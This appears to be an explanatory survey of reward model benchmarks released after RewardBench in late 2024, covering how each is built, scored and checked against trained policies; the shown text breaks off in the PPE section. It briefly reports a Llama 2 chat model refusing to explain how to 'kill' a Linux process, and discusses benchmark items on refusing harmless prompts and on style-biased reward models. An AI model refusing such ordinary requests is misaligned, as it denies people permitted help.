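# Reward model benchmarks after RewardBench, October to December 2024

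## What is a reward model, and what did RewardBench leave untested?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is meant to be higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use these scores in place of human judgement in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. During this training, a language model, called the policy, writes answers and is adjusted to favour those that the reward model scores highly. Faults in the reward model can therefore cause faults in the chatbot.

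A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and answers, with the better answer to each prompt already marked. It lets developers compare reward models without training a policy on each one. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, released the first such benchmark, RewardBench, in March 2024. By the end of November, other groups had published at least five more: RMB, JudgeBench, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), RM-Bench and VL-RewardBench.

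### From preference pairs to a score

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a hand-written reward function, and nobody knows how to write one for "a helpful answer". RLHF learns the reward from people's reactions instead. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace RLHF's modern form to two independent 2011 papers on learning from comparisons. They focus on the two-stage version, in which developers first fit a reward model to the feedback and then train a policy on the reward model's scores. They note that separating the stages has the practical benefit of letting developers evaluate the reward model in isolation, which reward model benchmarks require.

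The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). The labels may come from paid annotators, from votes on web forums or from another language model. To make the reward model, developers usually take a copy of a language model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise this loss over all the pairs:

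loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, σ of the score gap is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower, it is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 4 means little by itself.

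Developers commonly use the scores in three ways. The simplest is best-of-N, in which they sample N answers from the policy, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does change it. The policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is

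average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. If a policy pushes too far towards such a target, true quality stops rising or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a loop of writing and scoring. It uses the loss above but replaces r with β × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of it). A reward model can still supply the pairs by scoring a batch of sampled answers and labelling a high-scoring one chosen and a low-scoring one rejected. The log-ratio from a DPO-trained model is also a score, so benchmarks can rank such models as reward models.

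### Pairwise accuracy

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. Take four pairs:

| Pair | Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | correct |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | correct |
| 3 | −0.5 | −3.0 | correct |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | wrong |

Ranking three of the four pairs correctly gives an accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Pair 2 counts as much as pair 3, even though its margin was much smaller. If the rejected answer in pair 4 had scored 9.0 instead of 1.6, accuracy would still be 75%, but the reward model would be much more dangerous to use. In best-of-N, that bad answer would probably beat every other sample for its prompt, and PPO would steer the policy towards more answers like it.

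### What RewardBench contained

Before RewardBench, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of old preference datasets. Accuracy there tops out at around 60 to 70%, because the human annotators disagreed with one another. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, wanted pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug or a false statement, on which a good reward model ought to be right every time. They assembled 2,985 prompts, largely from existing evaluation sets, and sorted them into four categories:

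- **Chat** (358 prompts): everyday requests from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two popular chatbot evaluations.
- **Chat Hard** (456): MT-Bench answers with similar ratings, plus pairs from LLMBar, a dataset with trick cases for LLM judges (language models that say which of two answers is better). A rejected answer may be fluent and respond to a slightly different question.
- **Safety** (740): mostly dangerous or offensive requests, where the chosen answer is a refusal. For 250 harmless prompts with alarming words in them, refusing is the wrong answer.
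- **Reasoning** (1,431): 984 coding tasks in six programming languages from HumanEvalPack, with correct code against buggy code, and 447 mathematics problems from PRM800k, a dataset of worked solutions.

RewardBench scores each category by pairwise accuracy over its prompts, but in Reasoning it increases the weight of mathematics to match that of code. The overall score is a weighted average of the four categories and a fifth, Prior Sets, which is drawn from the older preference data and gets half weight because its labels are noisy.

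The June 2024 revision of the paper covers more than 80 models. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, ranked first with an overall score of 89.0. It scored 96.9 on Chat, 97.3 on Reasoning and 76.8 on Chat Hard.

Lambert and colleagues left open how RewardBench scores relate to a reward model's usefulness in RLHF. They listed this question among the benchmark's limitations, called answering it a crucial next step, and said that experiments with best-of-N and PPO were under way.

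### The complaints of autumn 2024

One objection to RewardBench was that, in some subsets, different models wrote the chosen and rejected answers. In the easiest Chat subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers and Alpaca 7B, a small early open model, wrote the rejected ones. The other two AlpacaEval subsets pair Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B, and Tülu 2 70B with an older OpenAI model. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued in *RM-Bench* that benchmark builders pair models this way to save money, and that it lets a reward model score well by recognising a powerful model's style. Such a test reveals little about whether the reward model would detect a small error in an otherwise identical answer.

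The objection applies much more to some parts of RewardBench than to others. It fits the AlpacaEval pairs, which make up 290 of the 358 Chat prompts and about 18% of the overall score. The mathematics pairs, worth another 11%, have a related weakness because they pair human-written reference solutions with faulty model output. But in many of the code pairs, the two answers differ by only one or two tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the LLMBar trick pairs often share a style. Lambert and colleagues also tried to keep chosen answers no longer than rejected ones, so that favouring longer answers would not help.

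Saturation was harder to dispute, because the best reward model scored 97% on Reasoning, which left almost no room to separate good models from better ones. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) called these reasoning sets "very saturated". They also suspected contamination, meaning that reward models had been trained on the test material, because developers widely train them on PRM800k, the source of RewardBench's mathematics problems. That inference is plausible, but they did not trace any particular score to contamination.

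In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, posted on GitHub, Nathan Lambert reported that some of the top reward models had trained on data that unintentionally overlapped with the benchmark. The data was Skywork's collection of 80,000 preference pairs, and the overlap came from machine-generated prompts mixed into it. According to the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Skywork released the collection in September 2024 and later issued a second version without samples that shared long word sequences with RewardBench. This overlap cannot explain ArmoRM's 97.3 on Reasoning, which was published in June, but it does mean that the top scores on the leaderboard in autumn 2024 partly reflected which models had trained on contaminated data.

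### No demonstrated link to trained policies

The most serious doubt, which Lambert had helped to raise before RewardBench, was whether higher reward scores lead to better downstream results. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) called this problem "objective mismatch", a term borrowed from robotics-style reinforcement learning, where an agent may learn a very accurate model of its surroundings that doesn't help with the task. In RLHF, developers optimise or measure the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation separately, and assume that progress in one carries over to the next. They take a rising reward during training as a sign of a better policy, and they consider the reward model a suitable target because it agrees with held-out preference labels, typically 60 to 75% of the time. Lambert and Calandra pointed out that nobody had proven the correlation between reward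 scores and downstream results. They listed several symptoms of the mismatch, including a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Theirs was a position paper, with no experiment to measure the size of the mismatch.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, again including Lambert, June 2024) reports an experiment with four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, the researchers trained one model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-labelled preferences, and the other on a larger mix of datasets. They scored each reward model on RewardBench, used it for best-of-16 selection among answers from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter policy, and then trained that policy with PPO on the reward model's scores.

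| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | Grade-school maths after PPO | Average of 11 evaluations after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

All four policies finished well above the starting model's average of 56.8, so training on a reward model clearly helped. The choice of reward model mattered far less, since the policies' PPO averages spanned only 1.2 points while the reward models' RewardBench scores spanned almost 19. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy, and the one with the lowest, the 13B UltraFeedback model, produced the second best. The best-of-16 ranking had the reward model that produced the best policy in first place, but it also had the 13B UltraFeedback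 model last.

The PPO training had used UltraFeedback prompts, which might have favoured the reward models trained only on that dataset. But when Ivison and colleagues repeated the training with more mathematics and code prompts, the four policies ranked in the same order.

This is thin evidence for any general rule, since it covers only four reward models and one policy, and gaps of a few tenths of a point may be noise. The PPO average also includes tests of factual knowledge, which preference training hardly changed in any of the experiments, so the differences in the average are smaller. Using the 70B UltraFeedback reward model instead of its 13B counterpart did raise the policy's mathematics score by 5 points. Still, the results show that a large lead on RewardBench does not necessarily produce a better policy.

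### Five new benchmarks

Papers published in October and November 2024 addressed different parts of this list. Liu and colleagues tested small errors and style, and Tan and colleagues tested hard problems with checkable answers. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued that the test prompts were too narrow in range and that choosing between two answers poorly reflects what a reward model does in training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced PPE, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) directly examined the missing link between benchmark scores and the performance of trained policies. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) extended the problem to models that judge answers about images.

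The teams building new benchmarks worked in parallel and were not always aware of each other's work. Frick and colleagues called RewardBench the "first and only previous" benchmark of its kind, although RMB had appeared days earlier. More specialised tests also came out between October and December 2024, including RewardMATH for mathematics, M-RewardBench for multiple languages and, in December, RAG-RewardBench for answers that draw on retrieved documents.

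Several RewardBench authors have since built a successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 benchmarks are still in use. *AdaJudge*, a January 2026 paper on a new reward modelling method, reports results on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Benchmark | Group | Date | Size | Source of labels | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMB | Zhou and colleagues, mainly Fudan University | October 2024 | over 18,000 pairs | GPT-4 ratings | Do reward models hold up across 49 real-world scenarios, and can they pick the best of several answers? |
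| JudgeBench | Tan and colleagues, UC Berkeley and Washington University in St. Louis | October 2024 | 350 pairs | known correct answers and automatic checks | Can LLM judges spot the wrong answer to a hard problem? |
| PPE | Frick and colleagues, UC Berkeley | October 2024 | 16,038 human-labelled pairs; 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | public votes on Chatbot Arena; automatic checks | Which measurements predict how people rate the trained policy? |
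| RM-Bench | Liu and colleagues, Fudan, Tsinghua and HKUST | October 2024 | 1,327 prompts with six answers each | built-in errors or refusals, checked by people; automatic checks for code and maths | Can reward models notice small errors and ignore style? |
| VL-RewardBench | Li and colleagues, University of Hong Kong and others | November 2024 | 1,250 pairs | existing or GPT-4o labels, verified by people | Can vision-language models judge answers about images? |

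## Can reward models tell a correct answer from a wrong one that looks as good?

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly use pairs in which one model wrote both answers, so that the answers differ in little besides correctness and reward models can't score well by recognising the better writer. VL-RewardBench instead uses pairs on which weaker judges had already failed. Scores on all three benchmarks were low in 2024, but the way each team chose its pairs or counted its results also lowered some scores, so a score of 50% on one benchmark is not equivalent to 50% on another.

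### Small errors and style in RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench from 1,327 prompts in four domains: chat (129), code (228), mathematics (529) and safety (441). GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. In code and mathematics, the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed it. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert an error into a correct answer after showing it 23 examples, such as giving the knee three cruciate ligaments or listing Ubuntu among web browsers. Human annotators then checked that the original was right and the altered version was wrong.

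The safety pairs are less closely matched. For 157 harmless prompts with alarming wording, GPT-4o wrote both the helpful answer and, when given an over-cautious instruction, the refusal. For 284 harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusal, but an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 wrote the harmful answer. About a fifth of RM-Bench therefore pairs answers from two different models, and those answers differ in far more than a detail.

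Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's usual output is long and uses Markdown, the markup behind headings, bold type and bullet points. The researchers had GPT-4o strip out the Markdown to get a plain detailed version, then summarise that to get a concise one. In chat, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the formatted ones over 400. Three chosen and three rejected versions give nine comparisons per prompt:

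| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Normal accuracy covers the three cells where the styles match. In the easy cells, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard cells, the wrong answer does. The overall score averages all nine cells and weights each domain equally.

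One of the prompts asks about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a concise correct answer a score of 4.48. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong. Adding a seven-word clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. The model therefore scored the correct answer just above the short wrong one, but failed the hard comparison by scoring it below the longer wrong one.

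This is style bias, a tendency to reward length or formatting regardless of whether the content is right. It was common among the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. Thirteen of their top twenty had a hard accuracy below 50%. Three of the twenty show how different the profiles could be:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
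| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The abstract of the RM-Bench paper gives 46.6% as the "average performance" of state-of-the-art models under style interference, but that is the hard accuracy of the Skywork model, whose average was 70.1%. The Skywork model could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since it scored 74.7% when the styles matched. A reward model that scored answers only on style, and chose at random when the styles were equal, would get 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard. A model that ignored style would get about the same accuracy on all three. The Skywork model lies somewhere between the two. SOLAR scored higher on hard than on easy, so a high hard accuracy can also come from a bias towards short, plain answers. The gap between easy and hard is therefore a better sign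 of style bias than the hard accuracy alone.

The Skywork model's scores also varied widely between domains, with 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. Without safety, where the choice is usually between refusing and complying, its average would be 61.5%. On the hard comparisons, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. PPO training against such a reward model could push a policy towards long, well-formatted wrong solutions.

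Liu and colleagues also compared DPO-trained models with ordinary reward models trained on the same four datasets. The DPO models were 2 to 5 points more accurate, but only when the score was computed by dividing the trained model's probability by the starting model's. Without that division, they did worse than the ordinary reward models on every dataset.

### Do RM-Bench scores carry over to policies?

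For a downstream validation, Liu and colleagues took four reward models from the Tülu 2.5 family, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset, and the four policies trained on them with PPO. All four policies started from Tülu 2 13B and used the same training settings. In one check, on style, the higher a reward model's hard accuracy in chat, the less its policy's result on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chatbot evaluation, depended on length and formatting. The trend is in the expected direction, but it is based on only four data points.

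The other check compared RM-Bench scores with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), meaning that a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 7% of the time if there were no real relationship. For RewardBench scores, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51).

The paper gives no sample size for these correlations, but both p-values are consistent with 12 points, which is what four reward models in three task groups would give. Those points are not independent, because each reward model and its policy appear three times, so the evidence is closer to four cases than to 12. Even with 12 independent points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.55 would be about −0.04 to 0.85, which includes RewardBench's 0.21. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, because code answers tend to share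 a style. That choice is reasonable, but it could also have affected the result.

Liu and colleagues write in the abstract that RM-Bench "strongly correlates" with policy performance, but in the body they call the correlation moderate and "trending toward significance", which is more accurate. They also found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores gave larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics, though they report no coefficient. They concede that the relationship may not hold for other starting models or training methods. RM-Bench may well predict policy performance better than RewardBench does, but this experiment is too small to show that.

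Newer models soon beat the 2024 scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on 26 million preference pairs that people and LLM judges had filtered together. Their main model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 92.8% on RM-Bench and 86.5% on its hard comparisons. An experimental version, which also learned from discarded pairs with the labels flipped, reached 96.0% and 93.5%. The loss function was the ordinary Bradley–Terry one, so training with it does not have to produce severe style bias. The starting model still mattered a good deal, since Qwen3-8B, trained on the same 26 million pairs, averaged only 82.6%, and 70.1% on the hard comparisons.

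Prompted LLM judges have improved too. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured 89.8% for Qwen3.5-27B with an ordinary judging prompt, and 91.5% when they gave it a written procedure with rubrics and tools. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored only 82.2% with the ordinary prompt. RM-Bench can therefore still separate models that score in the 70s and 80s, but the best model scores 96%, which leaves little room to separate the strongest ones.

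### JudgeBench and the two-order rule

Tan and colleagues wanted errors that are hard to find because the problem is hard. They reasoned that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. So they sampled several GPT-4o answers to each of a large set of difficult questions, kept only the questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, and paired one of each. Of 1,400 exam questions from the MMLU-Pro dataset, 347 qualified, and the researchers used 154.

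The other pairs cover reasoning (98), competition mathematics (56) and programming contests (42), bringing the total to 350. Style gives little clue to which answer is correct, since GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair and the correct and incorrect ones average 562 and 561 tokens. The automatic checker sometimes marked right answers wrong. In one case, GPT-4o chose the right option, I, but wrote it as "IIIIi" instead of the required "IIIII". To remove such errors, the researchers dropped every answer for which that checker and a second one, based on GPT-4o-mini, gave different results.

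LLM judges often favour whichever answer comes first or second, so each judge gets every pair twice, with the order swapped. It earns a point if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. It gets no point if it contradicts itself or declares two ties. A judge that guesses at random between the two answers would be right both times on 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer would score zero. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order makes no difference and random scores would earn 50%.

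Tan and colleagues still use 50% as the guessing level for judges, and so describe GPT-4o, which scored 50.9% with a basic prompt, as no better than chance. That would be fair for a judge that guesses but picks the same answer whichever is shown first, but not for one whose guesses change with the order. With a prompt that made the judge write its own answer first, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, 75.4%.

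The five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%, and the paper concludes that they match much more powerful language models. The scoring rule favors them, though. Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge, for instance, scored 57.4% and gave contradictory verdicts on 18.3% of the pairs, with no ties. Counting each verdict separately, it was right 66.6% of the time, slightly more than the best reward model. With only 350 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the ranking of the five reward models is also uncertain. Four of them scored exactly 50% on the programming pairs.

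The paper also tests whether judging an answer is easier than producing one. The researchers had four models solve the JudgeBench problems directly and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges:

| Model | Solving, all problems | Judging, all pairs | Solving, programming | Judging, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
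| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

The models' overall scores for judging pairs of answers were close to their scores for solving the problems, even though choosing between two answers should be easier than choosing among as many as ten options or writing a working program. In programming, all four models were better at solving than at judging. All four did better as judges in mathematics, where GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly. The two-order rule partly explains why the judging scores weren't higher, since a judge loses points for inconsistency and a solver answers only once. Even so, the results suggest that on hard problems a judge is limited by whether it could have found the answer itself.

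The method puts GPT-4o at some disadvantage, because it selects questions that GPT-4o answers unreliably. When Tan and colleagues built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead, Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o's also fell, from 56.6% to 53.9%, so the new pairs were probably harder in general.

JudgeBench has no downstream validation, because Tan and colleagues did not use any of the judges to train a policy or select answers. When they enlarged the MMLU-Pro portion from 154 pairs to 770, six judges kept the same order, which suggests that the ranking is stable but does not show that it is useful in practice.

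Scores have since risen, at first mainly because of reasoning models. A later version of the JudgeBench paper reports 80.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, with all 42 programming pairs correct. The experimental model from Liu, Zeng and colleagues is an ordinary reward model, and it does about as well. They report 83.4% for it and 86.2% for o3-mini, but those averages weight the four categories equally. If every pair counts equally, as in JudgeBench's own overall score, the reward model gets 81.7%, slightly above o3-mini's 80.9%.

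Chen and colleagues reached 85.2% on JudgeBench in 2026 using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with their written procedure, while the same model scored 67.1% with an ordinary prompt. OpenRS, a rival system in their comparison, reached 93.1%, but it used evaluation material prepared for each individual question, which the standard test does not supply. JudgeBench therefore still distinguishes between models, and its top scores leave somewhat more room for improvement than those on RM-Bench. The only proprietary judges in the 2026 comparison are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so it doesn't show how the strongest current models would do.

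### VL-RewardBench and pairs chosen for failure

Developers use vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to judge answers about images. Li and colleagues assembled 1,250 pairs to test such judges: 183 on general requests, 749 on hallucination (describing things that are not in the picture) and 318 on reasoning problems.

The general and hallucination pairs come from existing preference datasets. Four models with about 7 billion parameters each judged every candidate pair three times, and the researchers kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong by majority vote. This filter also keeps mislabeled pairs, because a correct judgment on them is marked wrong, so human reviewers discarded mistaken and ambiguous cases, leaving 932 pairs. The reasoning pairs did not go through this filter. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers, GPT-4o drafted the labels,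 and people checked them.

The filter strongly affects scores. A model that helped to choose the pairs should do very badly on them, since the test consists of its own mistakes, and related models will tend to share those mistakes. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four, scored 19.1% on hallucination, and its larger relative Qwen2-VL-72B scored 32.8%, both well below the 50% expected from guessing. On the unfiltered reasoning pairs, they scored 51.1% and 58.0%. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random from the same kinds of task, Gemini models exceeded 95%. A low score on VL-RewardBench therefore means that a judge fails on the cases where small models of 2024 failed, not that it is usually wrong about images.

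The best judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro at 62.5% and GPT-4o at 62.4%. These are macro averages, which give the three categories equal weight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.6%, close to the best open model, Llama 3.2 90B, at 53.9%.

Li and colleagues conclude that weak perception limits judges more than weak reasoning does. GPT-4o-mini, for example, misjudged 67.9% of the pairs that depended on whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning was 41.8%. But the researchers selected the perception pairs because small models got them wrong, and did not select the reasoning pairs that way. Higher error rates on perception are therefore to be expected, and the comparison can't show which ability is weaker in general.

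VL-RewardBench checked its scores against best-of-8 selection. Two small vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level problems with images, and each of six judges picked the best answer. GPT-4o's picks raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, the correlation between accuracy on VL-RewardBench and the gain from selection was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL-7B's answers and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B's.

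Those figures are much higher than RM-Bench's 0.55, but they come from only six judges. The 95% interval around 0.914 is about 0.40 to 0.99. MMMU-Pro also supplied some of the reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench, so the benchmark overlaps with the task meant to validate it. A judge that can solve college-level problems will do well at both, whatever the other pairs contribute. The experiment supports using VL-RewardBench to choose a judge for best-of-N on exam-style questions, but it did not involve training a policy.

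*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, avoided the small-model filter. Its 5,211 pairs cover correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. Experts, who were paid $250 an hour, labelled or checked the long answers in four of these areas. In the mathematics and knowledge sets, they discarded 40% of the remaining questions because an answer with the right result had reached it by faulty steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied at 72.0%, with GPT-4o at 71.5%, so Claude's nine-point deficit on VL-RewardBench disappears with a different choice of pairs. No judge scored above 61% at recognising hateful memes. The public release omits the 500 hateful-meme pairs for licensing reasons, which is why *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) counts 4,711.

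Results from 2026 suggest that VL-RewardBench still separates models, though unevenly. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists macro averages of 66.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.8% for Skywork-VL-Reward, a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. In *Rationale Matters* (2026), Proxy-GRM has the best overall accuracy, which counts each pair equally, at 75.2%. GPT-4o scored 65.8% on the same measure in 2024. Proxy-GRM scored 93.1% on hallucination, so most of its errors are in the general and reasoning pairs, which make up only two fifths of the benchmark.

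## Which measurements track results when the reward model is put to use?

RMB and PPE are designed around the two uses of a reward model, selecting answers and training policies. Zhou and colleagues built part of RMB from lists of answers, so that the test resembles best-of-N selection. For PPE, Frick and colleagues trained nine policies, each with a different reward model, had people vote on the results, and looked for the measurements that best predicted the votes. Both papers found that RewardBench scores predicted results poorly, but they have weaker evidence about what predicts results better.

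### RMB's prompts and labels

Zhou and colleagues took about 3,200 prompts, mainly from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They sorted these into 37 scenarios that test helpfulness, such as debugging or literary translation, and 12 that test harmlessness, such as privacy or self-harm. They dropped ordinary requests that Vicuna 7B, a weak early model, already handled well, and harmful requests that an early Mistral model already answered safely. Fourteen language models, from weak to strong, then wrote the answers.

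To label the data, GPT-4 listed up to five features of a good answer for each prompt, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 based on how many it had. Two answers formed a preference pair if their scores differed, but by less than 2.5 points. The paper reports over 18,000 pairs, although its counts by category add up to 17,131. Refusing a harmful request does not guarantee the higher score, because when two answers are equally harmless, the one with more useful guidance scores higher.

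On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4's labels for RMB agreed with human annotators 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. The annotators agreed with one another on only 70% of the helpfulness pairs, so GPT-4 could hardly have done much better there. They agreed with one another on 86% of the harmlessness pairs, which suggests that most people would reject a fair number of RMB's harmlessness labels.

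### The best-of-N test

Besides ordinary pairs, RMB has lists made up of one winning answer and at least two losing ones. The reward model passes a list only if it prefers the winner to every loser:

best-of-N accuracy = (1/M) × Σᵢ Πⱼ g(winnerᵢ, loserᵢⱼ)

M is the number of lists, and g is 1 if the reward model prefers the winner to that loser and 0 if it doesn't. The formula multiplies the results within each list, so a single mistake makes that list's score zero.

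GPT-4o, which topped the leaderboard as an LLM judge, had a pairwise accuracy of 0.815 on helpfulness. If its errors were independent, it would choose the winning response over both of two losing ones with probability 0.815² ≈ 0.66. Its best-of-N accuracy was 0.639. The eight ordinary reward models on the leaderboard all had best-of-N accuracies slightly above the square of their pairwise accuracy, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is expected because a reward model gives the winner one score and uses it in every comparison, so its mistakes tend to fall in the same lists. An LLM judge compares the winner with each loser separately, so it can make a new mistake each time.

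Zhou and colleagues recommend the best-of-N test because it is harder than the pairwise test and separates the models more. Much of this is arithmetic, since squaring accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.64 and 0.36, which widens a 20-point gap to 28. On helpfulness, the two tests rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so neither can predict results much better than the other. On harmlessness, the correlation is 0.65, so the choice of test matters more.

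Some models on the leaderboard also did much better on one goal than on the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest best-of-N accuracy on helpfulness (0.705) but came twelfth of 19 on harmlessness (0.518). Starling-RM-34B, the best ordinary reward model overall, came eleventh on helpfulness and second on harmlessness. Among ten top models, Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.57 between the two goals, which they interpret as a trade-off. Helpful answers tend to be detailed, while harmless ones often refuse, so a reward model that has learned to score one style highly may misjudge the other.

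Selecting models for high combined scores tends to produce a negative correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness even without a real trade-off, because a model that is weak on one must be strong on the other to make the list. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between the two best-of-N scores is about +0.55, so models that judge helpfulness well usually judge harmlessness well too. The trade-off appears only among the strongest models.

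### Does RMB predict best-of-N results?

Zhou and colleagues had reward models pick the best of five answers to prompts from MixEval (which combines tasks with known answers), its harder subset, the chatbot evaluation Arena-Hard, and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests). In some runs one policy wrote all five answers, and in others five small models wrote one each. They ranked the reward models by the quality of the answers picked, then compared that ranking with the ones from RMB and RewardBench using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

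RMB correlated positively with the results, generally more strongly in its best-of-N test than in its pairwise test, while RewardBench correlated poorly. Even the strongest correlations in Zhou and colleagues' summary chart are moderate, since its scale runs only from −0.3 to 0.6. With the eight ordinary reward models on the leaderboard, a Spearman correlation would need to reach about 0.74 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level. Positive results on several evaluations are more encouraging than a positive result on one, but they all come from the same few reward models.

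The experiment covers only best-of-N selection. Zhou and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because it is slow and unstable. They also left out LLM judges because using them for best-of-N selection would have required a lot of AI feedback and might have let biases build up.

Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, also objects that GPT-4 both labelled RMB and graded the answers in downstream tests such as Arena-Hard. A reward model whose preferences match GPT-4's would therefore do well on both, whether or not people liked its choices. Wang points out that GPT-4o leads the leaderboard and that Starling-RM-34B was trained on preferences labelled by GPT-4.

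The leaderboard doesn't entirely fit this explanation, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus as the labeller on pairs where all three human annotators agreed. On helpfulness, it matched the humans 85.4% of the time, against 84.7% for GPT-4, so the helpfulness labels may not depend much on which model supplies them. On harmlessness, it matched the humans 87.1% of the time, against 97.6% for GPT-4. Neither check removes the overlap in the validation itself, and removing it would require human graders.

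### PPE's votes and verified answers

PPE uses no LLM judge for its labels. One half consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The votes cover 20 models and more than 121 languages.

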